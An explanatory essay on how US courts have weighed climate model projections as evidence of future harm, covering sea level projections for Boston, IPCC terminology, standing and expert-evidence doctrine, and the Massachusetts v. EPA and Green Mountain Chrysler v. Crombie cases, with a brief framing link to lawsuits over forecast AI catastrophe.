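# Climate model projections as courtroom evidence of future harm, and what the record means for forecasts of AI catastrophe

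## How a climate projection is made, and what a court asks of a forecast of harm

A climate projection is an estimate of future climate, or of the effects of climate change, assuming greenhouse gas emissions follow a stated path. Scientists make projections by running computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Governments use them to plan sea walls and set vehicle standards. In 2007, the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the federal Environmental Protection Agency, partly over projected sea level rise. Since then, litigants in several countries have asked judges to act on climate damage that has not happened yet.

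Judges heard forecasts of harm before the climate cases, such as a surgeon's testimony about how an injured knee will age or an engineer's that a dam may fail. Climate forecasts run much further ahead, often to 2100, and depend on how much fuel other people decide to burn in the meantime. More recently, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have brought their own forecasts to court. These tend to rest on a trend, a survey or one expert's judgment rather than a physical model. The climate cases are the obvious place to see how judges treat a contested claim about a distant and very large harm.

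### From an emissions path to a flooded tunnel

A climate projection starts with an emissions scenario, an assumed future path of greenhouse gas emissions. Modellers feed it into a climate model without claiming that the world will follow it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, used five scenarios in its sixth and latest assessment. Judges can find them in the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Climate Science* (2025), a chapter of a manual for the federal courts. They range from a "very low" path, on which emissions reach net zero around 2050, to a "very high" one, on which emissions grow for most of the century. Researchers dispute whether the world could still follow the highest path. Better physics will not remove the uncertainty about future emissions, because they depend on human choices.

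Climate scientists call their results projections, not predictions, because each one states what will happen if emissions take a certain course. Hanle and Mastrandrea (2023) explain in *How Climate Science Works*, a training text for judges, that nobody can predict human decisions with precision, but scientists can compare the consequences of different ones. An advocate who presents the very high emissions path as the future is treating a projection as a prediction, and so is an opponent who calls the projection a failure because emissions took a different course.

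A global climate model divides the planet into a grid of cells 100 to 300 kilometres wide and solves equations for the conservation of mass and energy at each time step. A thunderstorm is much smaller than a cell, so modellers use a simplified statistical estimate of what storms do on average, called a parameterization. Different teams choose different parameterizations, so the same emissions produce different amounts of warming in different models. For some forty years the usual estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The IPCC now gives a best estimate of 3 degrees, in a range of 2.5 to 4.

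Scientists express this spread with a model ensemble. They run many models on one scenario, which shows how much teams disagree about the physics, or they run one model many times with tiny changes to its starting conditions, which shows how much the climate varies on its own. Someone has to interpret the spread before it can be read as a probability. In its fifth assessment, of 2013, the IPCC judged that the range holding 90 percent of its model results for sea level had only about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the IPCC widened its ranges in this way to allow for errors in the structure of the models. This adjustment is an expert judgment that a cross-examiner may fairly ask about.

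A harbour is smaller than a global model's grid cell, so scientists have to convert the model's results to local scale. In dynamical downscaling, they feed the global model's output into a regional model with cells of 1 to 50 kilometres. In statistical downscaling, they use past records to relate large weather patterns to local conditions. Natural variability is larger at local scale, and confidence in the projections is lower. For some regions, including the western United States, some models project more precipitation and others less. Engel and Overpeck (2013), in *Adaptation and the Courtroom*, point out that this is a serious problem for litigation, where local projections usually matter most.

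Sea level projections must also account for the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and ice sheets, shifting currents, and land that sinks or rises. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) uses a method in which Kopp and colleagues drew 10,000 possible futures from these factors at each of 1,091 tide gauges. It combines the draws with statistics of extreme water levels to calculate how often a flood of a given height will return. NASA's *Sea level projections from the IPCC 6th Assessment Report* (2021) gives the IPCC's projections for individual tide gauges. Engineers and economists then estimate the damage by identifying what stands at the height the water will reach.

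Boston is an example of this chain. The IPCC's likely range for the rise in global average sea level by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, is 0.28 to 0.55 metres on the very low emissions path and 0.63 to about 1 metre on the very high one. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Boston Coastal Storm Risk Management Study* (2026) lists the heights at which parts of the city flood, measured on the standard American scale for land elevation. The lowest downtown wharves flood at 7.5 feet, Border Street in East Boston at 8, and the East Boston portals of the Sumner and Callahan road tunnels at 9.3. A storm that would have raised the water to 7.3 feet at the 1995–2014 sea level would have stopped just short of the wharves. The same storm in 2100 would start from a higher sea level and could flood them.

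| | Very low emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Global sea level rise by 2100 | 0.9 to 1.8 ft | 2.1 to about 3.3 ft |
| Height of the same storm in 2100 | 8.2 to 9.1 ft | 9.4 to about 10.6 ft |
| What floods | Wharves and Border Street | Wharves, Border Street and the tunnels |

The sum is rough because it assumes the sea at Boston rises at the global average rate. Boston's gauge shows a rise of 2.97 millimetres a year since 1921, and 4.37 a year between 1983 and 2023. The sum also adds the rise directly to the storm's water level, whereas Corps engineers model how the water moves.

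Official planners in Boston use still other numbers. Corps rules require three sea-level curves, none of which starts from an emissions scenario. One continues the rate the gauge has recorded, and the other two accelerate according to National Research Council formulas. They put mean sea level in 2100 about 1.4, 2.3 and 5 feet above its 1992 level. (The study's text gives the top figure for 2090 and its table gives it for 2100, an inconsistency opposing counsel could raise.) Massachusetts plans for a mean sea level of 7.6 feet in 2100, compared with 4.67 feet on the Corps's highest curve, with both measured on the same elevation scale.

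The chance that the sea will exceed the state's figure for the harbour varies more than thirtyfold, depending on assumptions about emissions and ice. On the highest emissions path of the IPCC's fifth assessment, the chance is 0.5 percent. If the projection allows for the possibility that the ice sheets become unstable, the chance is 17 percent on the same path and 5 percent on a moderate one.

Scientists find the ice the harder of the two. Slangen and colleagues class the long-term loss of Antarctic ice as "deep uncertainty", meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. The framework behind the IPCC's local sea level figures can generate seven alternative probability distributions, as *Bangladesh's Amplified Coastal Storm Tide Hazard from Tropical Cyclones* (2023) describes. The IPCC draws its worst ice-sheet case as a separate dashed curve, outside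 its likely ranges, because it has low confidence in projections of the processes involved but cannot rule those processes out.

### How well past projections have done

The core equations of climate models express laws of motion, heat and fluid flow that physicists have known for about two centuries, and laboratory work in the 1850s showed that carbon dioxide traps heat. This physics gives modellers some justification for projecting beyond observed conditions, whereas someone who extends a line fitted to past temperatures has only the fit to justify it. The physical justification is weaker for clouds, rainfall and ice sheets, where the models rely on approximations.

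Modellers usually test a climate model with a hindcast, in which they start the model at a past date, run it forward and compare the result with instrument records. Models do well at reproducing global temperature. When modellers remove human emissions from the same runs, the simulations show no rapid warming and no longer match the records. The weakness of a hindcast is that modellers already know the answer and calibrate models on the same kinds of observations.

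Old forecasts are a stricter test of climate models. Hanle and Mastrandrea describe a comparison of 17 global temperature projections, from models dating from 1970 to 2007, with the temperatures later observed. Fourteen were accurate. The National Academies add that the projections match observations best after a correction for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The correction is fair when testing the physics, since each projection applies only to its own emissions scenario. But someone deciding whether to build a sea wall can't make that correction, because future emissions aren't yet known.

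The record for sea level is shorter and more mixed. Slangen and colleagues report that the IPCC's 2013 projections, which run to 2100, show almost the same trend as observations for 2007 to 2018. Models account for 99 percent of the rise between 2006 and 2015, but only 51 percent of the rise between 1901 and 1990.

The best-known error in climate projections was an underestimate of sea level rise. For decades scientists disagreed about when the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up, and without a consensus the IPCC left its disintegration out of the projected rise. When the fifth assessment included a contribution from Antarctic ice flow, the total projected rise increased by 60 percent. Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues, who traced the history, blame a habit among scientists of "erring on the side of least drama". This episode is a problem for a defendant who argues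 that official projections exaggerate, but also for a plaintiff, who has to explain how the consensus could be so far off on such an important quantity.

### How the IPCC writes its reports

Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 member governments run it. It assesses published climate research but does none itself. Its scientists do this every six or seven years in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Experts review each draft, and then governments and experts review it again. Some of the scientists also write a Summary for Policymakers, which the member governments must approve line by line. The governments approve the full reports in much less detail.

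Critics object that the IPCC is political because governments control it. The stronger reply is that governments with opposed interests, including oil exporters and sinking islands, all accept the same sentences in its reports. The National Academies reply instead that some people complain the IPCC overstates the danger and others that it understates it, which suggests no pervasive bias, but such complaints prove little by themselves. US appeal courts and the Supreme Court have treated the reports as authoritative, and an expert witness will often do little more than explain what the IPCC found and how it bears on the case.

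Those sentences use a fixed vocabulary for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The IPCC rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or that experts differ, not that the claim is false, though a lawyer can easily make it sound that way to a jury.

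### Four legal tests

The question a judge asks about a forecast depends on where it enters the lawsuit. In a US federal court the earliest question is standing, the right to sue at all. A plaintiff needs an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court's order could remedy (redressability). The standard statement of this test is in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group challenged a rule that freed US agencies from checking how their projects abroad affected endangered species. Two of its members had seen the habitat of such animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and meant to go back. The Supreme Court held that plans to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury. It also held that the plaintiff's burden grows as the case proceeds: general allegations are enough in a complaint, sworn evidence must support them at summary judgment, and the plaintiff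 must prove them at trial if the defendant disputes them.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts under a new surveillance law. An appeals court had let the case proceed because the interception was reasonably likely. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that the harm had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fear depended on a string of guesses about whom officials would target, under what authority, and with what success. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, in cases where the risk led plaintiffs to spend money on avoiding it. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it presented the two standards as alternatives. The Court has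 not put a percentage on either, which leaves lower courts considerable room to decide how likely a harm must be.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows that a plaintiff can forecast a plausible harm and still lose if too many steps separate it from the act being challenged. Doctors who oppose abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. They forecast that more patients would suffer complications and that they themselves would have to treat some of them. A unanimous Court found the links too speculative and said plaintiffs must show a "predictable chain of events" from the government's action to their injury.

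Admissibility, whether the judge lets the evidence in at all, is a separate matter. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. As amended in December 2023, it requires the side that offers an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the judge or jury, it has a basis in sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The amendment answered judges who had been waving through doubts about the expert's data, or the way the expert applied a method, as matters for the jury. Behind the rule stands *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made the trial judge responsible for checking reliability and suggested some factors to consider:

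- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- standards that control how experts use the method
- general acceptance in the field

Some state courts still apply the older test of *Frye v. United States* (1923), which asks only about general acceptance.

Climate projections easily meet some of these factors but do badly on one, the error rate. Engel and Overpeck concede that nobody can run a randomized trial on the planet, so a projection for 2100 has no known error rate in the sense that a blood test has one. Hindcasts, ensembles and the record of old projections have to stand in for it. Projections do best on peer review and general acceptance, where Hanle and Mastrandrea argue that a scientific consensus more than meets what courts require. That is true of global warming but less so of one consultant's downscaled estimate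 for one beach. An appeal court will overturn the trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion, and a plaintiff whose only expert is excluded often loses the case.

When a federal agency has already used a model, the court reviews the agency's decision. The Administrative Procedure Act tells judges to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, they ask whether the agency looked at the relevant data and gave a rational explanation for its choice. The Supreme Court has given agencies wide latitude on forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), it upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, and wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential".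 Engel and Overpeck cite scholars who doubt that judges defer this much to agency science. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean but did not change this deference on facts. Courts can also defer to an agency that declines to rely on a projection, provided it explains why.

In a civil trial, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. The judge's conclusion is a finding of fact, which appeal courts rarely overturn. Scientists set a much higher standard for themselves. They commonly hold back a claim until the probability of a chance result falls below 5 percent, which the National Academies say makes published estimates of climate change conservative. An outcome that the IPCC calls "likely" meets the civil standard,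 while one it calls "about as likely as not" may or may not.

### One forecast in front of four judges

Suppose an engineer studies the only water treatment plant in a coastal town. She runs a published storm-surge model a thousand times, assuming an intermediate emissions path. The plant floods before 2060 in 150 of the runs, so she forecasts a 15 percent chance of flooding by then.

The town sues, and the first judge asks about standing. A harm with a 15 percent chance of happening is not "certainly impending", but it may well be a "substantial risk", especially if the town has already started paying to raise its pumps. But if the town is suing over the permit for a single pipeline, the engineer's model will give 15 percent with or without the pipeline, so the suit probably fails on causation and redressability.

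A second judge has to rule on whether the engineer may testify, and the size of her estimate hardly matters to that ruling. Her method has a publication record, and she can show how the model performed on past storms. If she had reached the same 15 percent by reflecting on a long career, the judge could well have excluded it.

The third court is reviewing a federal agency's rule that relies on her figure to make plants like this one raise their equipment. The owners say the true risk is 8 percent. Even if the judge agrees with them, the rule stands if the agency considered the competing estimates and gave a sensible reason for choosing hers.

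The fourth judge hears the full trial, and the outcome depends on what the town must legally prove. If it must prove that the plant will flood, it loses, because its own expert puts the chance of flooding at only 15 percent. If it must prove that the owner is running a risk that a careful owner would guard against, the judge needs only to find it more likely than not that the 15 percent estimate is sound. The owner's lawyer can still fairly ask how likely the intermediate path is. The IPCC assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so the engineer cannot look up the answer, and the judge will have to decide whether the town needs one.

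## Massachusetts v. EPA (2007): projected sea level rise as an injury

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) began in October 1999, when 19 private organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for air pollutants from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress replaced "endangers" with that wording in 1977 so that the agency could act before harm was certain.

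The EPA refused the petition in 2003. It said that the Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases, and that it would not use such a power anyway while scientists could not "unequivocally" establish a causal link between the gases and the warming. Massachusetts, eleven other states, several local governments and a group of environmental organizations challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The EPA argued that none of them had standing, because global warming harms everyone and American cars contribute too little for a court order to make a difference. The three appeals judges disagreed about standing. One set the question aside, one found that no challenger had standing, and one thought Massachusetts had shown it. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for Massachusetts by five votes to four.

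### What the declarations projected

The D.C. Circuit reviews this kind of agency decision directly, without a trial, so a petitioner has to prove standing with written evidence. The petitioners filed 43 declarations (sworn written statements). Most of the argument about the coast relied on four of them.

The sea level figures came from Michael MacCracken, a physicist who had spent more than thirty years at a national laboratory and had contributed to all three IPCC assessments up to then. *Declaration of Michael C. MacCracken*, signed in 2004, reported the IPCC's projection that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. MacCracken thought a rise in the central part of that range, 20 to 70 centimetres, was more likely. The emissions scenarios behind these figures assumed no new policy to cut emissions. He called some of these scenarios the "most probable", although the IPCC gives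 them no probabilities.

Christian Jacqz used a computer program to map the state's coast and its elevation, and estimated that the state could lose roughly 14 acres per mile of coastline to the projected rise by 2100. He conceded that the program's elevations were wrong by about 30 centimetres on average and by as much as 70. Paul Kirshen, who studied flooding in Boston at Tufts University, projected that floods of a size that now comes once in 100 years would come once in ten. Karst Hoogeboom, a state official, listed the state property at risk, including about 53 coastal parks, beaches and reserves. He expected the sea to cover a significant fraction of the state's coastal property, permanently or during storms, and estimated that repairs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

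The EPA did not contest any of this and fought the case on the law instead. It would have had trouble replying, because it had described the National Research Council's 2001 report, which recorded an accelerating rise in sea level, as an objective assessment of the science, and had agreed with President George W. Bush that the country had to address climate change. Nobody cross-examined the four declarants, and no judge ruled on whether their methods met Rule 702 or *Daubert*. In the later *Declaration of Michael C. MacCracken* (2014), for a different lawsuit, MacCracken recalled that he had prepared his first declaration to support standing.

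Small errors got through because there was no opponent to correct them. The Supreme Court wrote that the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century "as a result of global warming", but MacCracken had written only that warming "contributed significantly" to that rise. The difference matters because Slangen and colleagues found that models account for only about half of the rise over most of that century.

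### The majority: a small reduction in a large risk

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, first considered who was suing. Congress had given anyone whose petition the EPA rejects a right to challenge the rejection in court. A person with such a procedural right can sue, in the words of *Lujan*, "without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". Some possibility that winning would make the agency reconsider is enough.

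Stevens also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state. He relied on a 1907 case in which Georgia sued copper companies in Tennessee whose fumes were killing its forests. He reasoned that a state gives up powers when it joins the Union. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to cut its emissions, and it cannot negotiate a treaty with China, so it depends on the federal government to act for it. He concluded that the state was "entitled to special solicitude" when the Court considered its standing, but he did not explain how much easier this made the test.

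Stevens then went through the ordinary elements of standing. The injury was the loss of coastal land the state owned, which the rising sea had "already begun to swallow", according to uncontested declarations. This injury was concrete even though millions of other people faced similar losses. On causation, the EPA accepted that emissions cause warming, and American transport produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, enough to rank as the third-largest emitter behind the European Union and China. On the remedy, he wrote that agencies solve large problems a step at a time, so a plaintiff need not show that one step would solve the whole problem. He added that cutting American emissions would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere".

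Stevens's summary contains the sentence most useful to people who fear distant disasters: "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real." In a footnote, he quoted two appeals court opinions that support the same view. According to one, the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in its probability that a plaintiff has to show. According to the other, even a small probability of injury is enough if the court's order would reduce it. Read on their own, these passages would let someone sue over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. But Stevens had already found that Massachusetts was losing land, so the Court did not need them to decide the case. Six years later, in *Clapper*, the Court applied a much stricter standard.

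The majority held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the EPA had refused to act for reasons the Act does not allow, such as the President's negotiating position abroad. It did not hold that the projections were accurate, nor did it order the EPA to regulate. If the science was too uncertain to judge whether the gases contributed to warming, the agency had to say so. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a separate dissent that it had already done so at length.

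### The dissent: a century of compounded estimates

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Scalia and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have dismissed the case without reaching the Clean Air Act because the petitioners had brought to the courts a problem that, in his view, belonged to Congress and the President. He stressed that dismissal implied no view on whether warming was real or serious.

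Roberts first attacked the special treatment of states. He argued that the Georgia case concerned which remedies a state could get, and that nobody there doubted the fumes were doing harm. Neither the petitioners, their many supporters, nor the judges below had cited it. The statute gave states and private parties the same right to sue. A state suing on behalf of its citizens normally has to show more than a private plaintiff, because it must prove both an injury to them and an interest of its own. The majority had also relied on the state's loss of property, an injury that any landowner could claim. Roberts read the "special solicitude" as an unspoken admission that Massachusetts could not pass the ordinary test for standing.

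Roberts looked at the declarations of injury more closely than the majority had. Only one sentence in them linked sea level rise around Boston to climate change, and it did so without elaboration. The same declarant named sinking land as another significant cause. Roberts also compared MacCracken's estimate of a likely rise of 20 to 70 centimetres with the errors in Jacqz's map. If the program could place land too low by as much as the sea was expected to rise, he wrote, it was "difficult to put much stock in the predicted loss of land". He added that accepting "a century-long time horizon and a series of compounded estimates" would leave the requirement of an imminent injury "utterly toothless".

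Roberts found causation even weaker. Domestic vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and the petitioners wanted standards only for new ones. Linking that fraction of 4 percent to lost land in Massachusetts depended on everything the EPA had listed as uncertain, from how much carbon the oceans absorb to how clouds respond. Roberts also doubted that the standards would remedy the injury, because about 80 percent of emissions came from outside the United States and growth in China and India would probably outweigh any American reduction. MacCracken had declared that other countries were "very likely" to copy American standards and technology, but Roberts called such statements "conclusory (not to say fanciful)". He said the majority had proved that emissions would fall a little and then assumed that this would save land.

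### Who had the better argument

The average elevation error is larger than the low end of the projected rise, and the largest error equals the high end. This is less damaging than it looks, because errors of this kind can run in either direction. Suppose the map puts a beach car park 50 centimetres above the tide line, and the sea rises by 70. The car park stays dry if its true height is 80 centimetres, but floods decades earlier than the map suggests if its true height is 20. Roberts considered only the possibility that the land is higher than mapped. Over a long coastline the errors would partly cancel unless the program tended to err in one direction, and neither opinion settles whether it did. An expert for the EPA could have pressed that question at a hearing.

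Massachusetts didn't need the map to show that it would lose some land, though, because it owned beaches, which lie at the water's edge whatever height a program assigns to them. Jacqz's error affects how many acres the state would lose. Stevens wrote in a footnote that the state did not have to establish the exact boundaries of its "soon-to-be-flooded land".

The argument about compounded estimates confuses two kinds of chain. In *Clapper*, the plaintiffs would be harmed only if officials made a particular series of choices. If a chain has five such steps and each is 80 percent likely, there is only a 33 percent chance that all of them happen. In a sea level projection, by contrast, uncertainty about emissions, warming and ice changes how far the sea rises, and even the lowest figure in the IPCC's range was a rise of 9 centimetres. Later projections also support the petitioners, since all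 of the IPCC's current likely ranges for 2100 start well above that.

Roberts was right that the declarations contained little about loss already under way, but stronger evidence of it existed. Boston's tide gauge shows a rise of about 30 centimetres in a century. A global rise of 10 to 20 centimetres would account for a third to two thirds of that, with sinking land and local conditions behind much of the rest. Kirshen had given a similar figure in the Tufts Journal's *Heating up* (2003), attributing six inches (15 centimetres) of Boston's rise to global warming.

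The wording of earlier cases supported Roberts's objection to the century-long horizon, but the purpose of the imminence requirement helps him less. The Court had explained in *Lujan* that the requirement exists to screen out speculative injuries, and a slow harm can be nearly certain. The Court also gave an example there that fits the coast fairly well: someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental study even if the dam will take many years to build.

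The dam example supports Roberts on the remedy, however. If the builder finishes the dam, the neighbour's land floods. The only doubt is whether a proper study would change the agency's decision, and a procedural right excuses that doubt. For Massachusetts, it was also uncertain whether a different decision would save any land. As a rough estimate, suppose the EPA's standards eliminated all greenhouse gases from American vehicles, the full 4 percent, and sea level rise shrank in proportion. The standards would take 2.8 centimetres off a rise of 70 and less than one centimetre off a rise of 20. Jacqz's figure of 14 acres lost per mile would fall by about half an acre. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because the standards would cover only new cars and past emissions have already made some further rise unavoidable.

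Half an acre per mile is more than nothing, and Stevens was right that growth in China does not cancel it. If the United States emits less, the sea in 2100 will be slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, unless other countries emit more as a result. But no one could say which half-acre would be saved, so a plaintiff who had to show that the order would *likely* save identifiable land would have failed. The majority could find standing only by accepting a slight reduction in risk as a remedy. Whether that is enough is a legal question that better models would not have resolved. Massachusetts had a stronger case than the EPA on injury but a weaker one on redress, where it won partly because Congress had authorized such challenges and partly because it was a state.

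### Later courts and the size of the contribution

Stevens gave several reasons for finding standing without saying which were essential, so lower courts could not tell how far the ruling reached. Farber (2011), in *The Aftermath of a Heavyweight*, reported that they were struggling with the passage on standing four years later.

The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify the standing question in 2011, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*. A group of states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies, asking a judge to cap their carbon emissions as a public nuisance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor did not take part, and the other eight split evenly. Four thought that at least some of the plaintiffs had standing under *Massachusetts*. The other four thought that none did, either because they held to Roberts's dissent in *Massachusetts* or because they thought this case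 was different. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no precedent, so the case went ahead. The plaintiffs then lost unanimously because the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal nuisance claim by giving the EPA the job of regulating carbon dioxide.

Private plaintiffs did worse in *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), where two environmental groups wanted Washington State's regulators to set greenhouse gas limits for five oil refineries. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the groups had no standing because they could not connect the refineries to the local damage their members described. It called the refineries' effect on the global climate "scientifically indiscernible". The groups also could not claim the special solicitude given to a sovereign state, and they lacked the procedural right that had made it easier for Massachusetts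 to establish standing.

| Case | Who sued | Emissions at stake | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | States, local governments, environmental groups | US transport, over 6% of the world's carbon dioxide | Yes, 5–4 |
| *American Electric Power* (2011) | States, New York City, land trusts | Five power companies, 2.5% of the world's carbon dioxide from human activity | Tied 4–4 |
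| *Bellon* (2013) | Two environmental groups | Five refineries, 5.9% of one state's greenhouse gases | No |

The percentages in the first and last rows are nearly the same, but the first is a share of the world's emissions and the last is a share of Washington State's. The Supreme Court has never said how large a contribution must be to support standing. *Bellon* also shows that a better climate projection can do little for a plaintiff whose problem is that the defendant's share of emissions is too small. The *Massachusetts* ruling comes up again in *Hunt v. OpenAI*, a suit over future harm from artificial intelligence.

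States have also relied on the ruling in immigration cases. When Texas and its allies challenged a federal immigration programme in 2014, they filed a copy of MacCracken's sea level declaration as an exhibit to show how little a state had needed to sue in 2007. The next year, an appeals court granted them special solicitude over the cost of issuing driving licences. The Supreme Court has since become less receptive to the idea. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it refused to let Texas and Louisiana challenge federal priorities for immigration arrests, and a footnote distinguished *Massachusetts* as a case about a petition that a statute expressly allowed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, advised lower courts to leave special solicitude "on the shelf".

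The 2007 decision remains binding, although all five justices in the majority have left the Court. A training module for judges by Nevitt (2025) still begins its account of sea level law with standing. The EPA also treated the decision as still in force. When it proposed repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, it tried to distinguish or narrow the ruling, an approach criticized in comments published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The agency repealed the finding in February 2026. In June, when the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) pressed the agency to answer petitions against the repeal, the legal challenge was pending in the D.C. Circuit, where Massachusetts v. EPA had started.

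## Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie (2007): climate projections put to the reliability test

Nobody cross-examined the scientists whose declarations supported Massachusetts. A few weeks after the Massachusetts ruling, carmakers could question two other climate experts at a trial in Vermont, and asked the judge to exclude their testimony as unreliable.

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission limits for new cars. California can with a waiver from the EPA, and other states may then copy its limits. In 2004 California adopted limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, and Vermont copied them the next year. The limits allowed a large manufacturer's new cars and small trucks to emit an average of 323 grams per mile in 2009, falling to 205 in 2016. Cars emit less carbon dioxide mainly by burning less fuel, so General Motors, DaimlerChrysler, two trade associations and three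 dealers argued that the limits were really fuel economy standards, which federal law reserves to the federal government. They sued George Crombie, who ran Vermont's natural resources agency, and two other officials.

Chief Judge William Sessions of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont heard the case without a jury over sixteen days in April and May 2007. About thirty pages of his opinion in *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* (2007) deal with whether the two climate experts could testify.

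### What the state's experts projected

Vermont's main climate witness was James Hansen, who had directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies since 1981. He compared two futures. In the first, based on two of the IPCC's emissions scenarios, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grow by about 2 percent a year and the planet warms by two to three degrees Celsius. In the second, his own "alternative scenario", emissions fall slowly at first and faster later in the century. Atmospheric carbon dioxide stabilizes at 475 parts per million by 2100, compared with 383 at the time of the trial, and further warming stays below one degree.

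Hansen testified that the first future would take the planet past a "tipping point", after which large changes need little or no further push. He was most concerned about the ice sheets. About 3.5 million years ago the world was two to three degrees warmer than now, and the sea was 25 metres higher. At the end of the last ice age the sea rose 20 metres in 400 years. More recently, satellites had recorded Greenland and West Antarctica losing ice, and Greenland's largest ice stream had doubled its iceberg discharge in five years.

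In a 2005 essay, Hansen had projected that two to three degrees of warming would probably raise the sea by at least six metres within a century. At trial he called a large rise virtually certain if emissions kept growing, but he conceded that no model could predict its size or timing. He also said that three more degrees would eventually put the whole East Coast of the United States under water. That projection had no date and described the ice sheets after they had fully adjusted to the warming. He also projected the extinction of a significant fraction of the planet's species, and more intense drought in the western United States and around the Mediterranean.

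Barrett Rock, a botanist at the University of New Hampshire, testified about Vermont. He used temperatures from two global models that a regional assessment for the federal government had downscaled to New England. One projected 6 degrees Fahrenheit of warming by 2100, and the other projected 10. He said New England would eventually lose its maple trees with either amount. He also said that autumn colours would fade, ski resorts would get less snow, and syrup makers would suffer because sap runs only when nights below 27 degrees alternate with days above freezing.

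The carmakers answered with John Christy, Alabama's state climatologist and a professor at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. He testified that the evidence did not support the rapid rise in sea level that Hansen projected, and he called climate models "scientifically crude at best".

### The objections, factor by factor

The carmakers argued that Hansen's opinions on the tipping point and the ice sheets met none of the *Daubert* criteria, but they did not dispute his credentials.

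The plaintiffs objected that nobody had tested the theory in a controlled experiment. Sessions noted that they had not described such an experiment. The only conclusive test would be to let the planet warm by two or three degrees and watch the ice, and he thought it "ridiculous" to exclude the testimony because that had not happened yet. He accepted the geological record and model results as substitutes.

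This was a weak test for the ice sheets, because Hansen had built his theory on the geological record and the theory was bound to fit it. Hindcasts have the same weakness. The ice sheet that collapsed so quickly at the end of the ice age was also at a lower latitude than those of Greenland and Antarctica. Hansen replied that greenhouse gases are now pushing the climate much harder than anything did then. That is a good reason to think a fast collapse is possible, but not a basis for predicting which century it would happen in.

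Hansen's views on these questions had also received little peer review. He had published his alternative scenario in 2000, but the six-metre projection came from an editorial essay that was not peer-reviewed. A peer-reviewed paper on his sea level theory is dated 7 May 2007, four days after he testified. Sessions conceded that Hansen's views had not been extensively reviewed, but thought it enough that other scientists had seen them and that Hansen had not formed them just for the lawsuit.

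Sessions admitted Hansen's testimony because other evidence supported his conclusion, even though no one could give an error rate for his forecast. Sessions reasoned that a judge can expect an error rate from a screening test for a disease, but not from a prediction about the future of the planet. The carmakers had also tried to exclude K.G. Duleep, an engineer who estimated how far existing technology could cut cars' emissions. Duleep could show how accurate his model was. He had checked it against the measured fuel economy of real cars, and when he and the carmakers' own expert fed the same inputs into their two models, the results differed by no more than 4 percent. Hansen could offer no comparable evidence for his forecast.

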